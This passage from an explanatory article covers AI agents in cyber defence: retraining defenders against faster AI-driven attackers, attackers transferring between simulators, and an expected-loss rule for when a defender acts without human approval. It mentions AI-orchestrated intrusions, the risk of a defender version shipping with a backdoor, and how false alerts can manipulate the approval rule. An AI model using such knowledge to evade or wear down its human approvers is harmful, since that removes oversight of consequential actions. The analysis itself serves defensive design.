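In September 2026, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argued that defenders can do much with AI but cannot use it in the same way as attackers. The post quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems". A defender who wants to take a payroll server offline has to consider everyone whose pay depends on it, while an attacker may only need a working exploit.

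### Retraining against faster attackers

AI agents now carry out parts of real intrusions. Hicks and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on what the company called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advised organisations on attacks built with "agentic offensive frameworks", which, as the title suggests, exploit well-known weaknesses more quickly.

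Suppose an organisation retrains its defender every 30 days, and attackers need 20 days to find a way past each version. The defender is then vulnerable for 10 days in every 30, or a third of the time. If AI agents cut the search to two days, the defender is vulnerable 93% of the time. Retraining weekly would only reduce that to 71%.

Frequent retraining also leaves less time for testing, so a new version might go into use with a backdoor or be worse at stopping older attacks. Retraining may not fix the weakness either, as the further training of KEEP against Wrecker showed. Organisations also need protection that does not depend on predicting the attacker's next move, such as repairing known weaknesses promptly and limiting what each account can reach.

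Attackers can reuse what they learn, too. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved trained attackers between simulators without retraining them. Attackers that won 60.5% of the time in their original simulator still won 45.2% of the time after the move. They lost no performance when the simulators were closely matched. An attacker may therefore be able to practise usefully without an exact copy of the target network.

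Training defenders on realistic networks is slow. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a defender that trains directly on an emulated network and receives updates less than ten seconds apart. At ten seconds per step, the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues used to train each MiniCAGE defender would take about 289 days on one network.

FOE-Dreamer shortens this by learning a model of the network from limited experience and doing most of its training inside that model. This avoids writing a simulator by hand, but the learned model can also contain mistakes that a policy adapts to. The emulated network runs real software with simulated users, so the defender would still have to move to a network with real users and attackers.

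### When to act without approval

The case for acting at machine speed depends on how much damage an intruder can do while the defender waits for a person. The case for approval depends on how much damage a mistaken response would do before somebody reverses it. If p is the probability that an alert is real, D is the damage from waiting and C is the cost of a mistaken response, acting immediately has the lower expected loss when:

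p × D > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + D)

This assumes that the response would stop a real intruder and that the person makes the right decision. Suppose approval takes 15 minutes. The table shows how sure the defender should be before it acts alone, first when an intruder would do 20 units of damage in that time and then when a faster one would do 180.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Slower intruder | Faster intruder |
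|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Block one connection to a server | 5 | 20% | 3% |
| Isolate the server | 60 | 75% | 25% |

On the network of 10,000 machines, where 9% of alerts are real, the defender should isolate a laptop immediately but ask before blocking the server's connection or isolating the server. Against the faster intruder, it should block the connection without asking, but still ask before isolating the server unless it has more evidence.

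An attacker can exploit this rule by triggering false alerts. If only 1% of alerts were real, the defender should go back to asking for approval before blocking a connection, which would give the attacker more time. The false alerts could also overwhelm the people who approve responses, or lead them to approve everything out of habit.

Designers therefore have to decide what happens when nobody replies. One option is a temporary block that expires unless a person extends it. This gives staff time to investigate and prevents a mistaken block from causing a long outage. An attacker could wait for the block to expire or keep triggering new ones, so the defender also needs a limit on repeated blocks and a way to alert someone when it reaches that limit.
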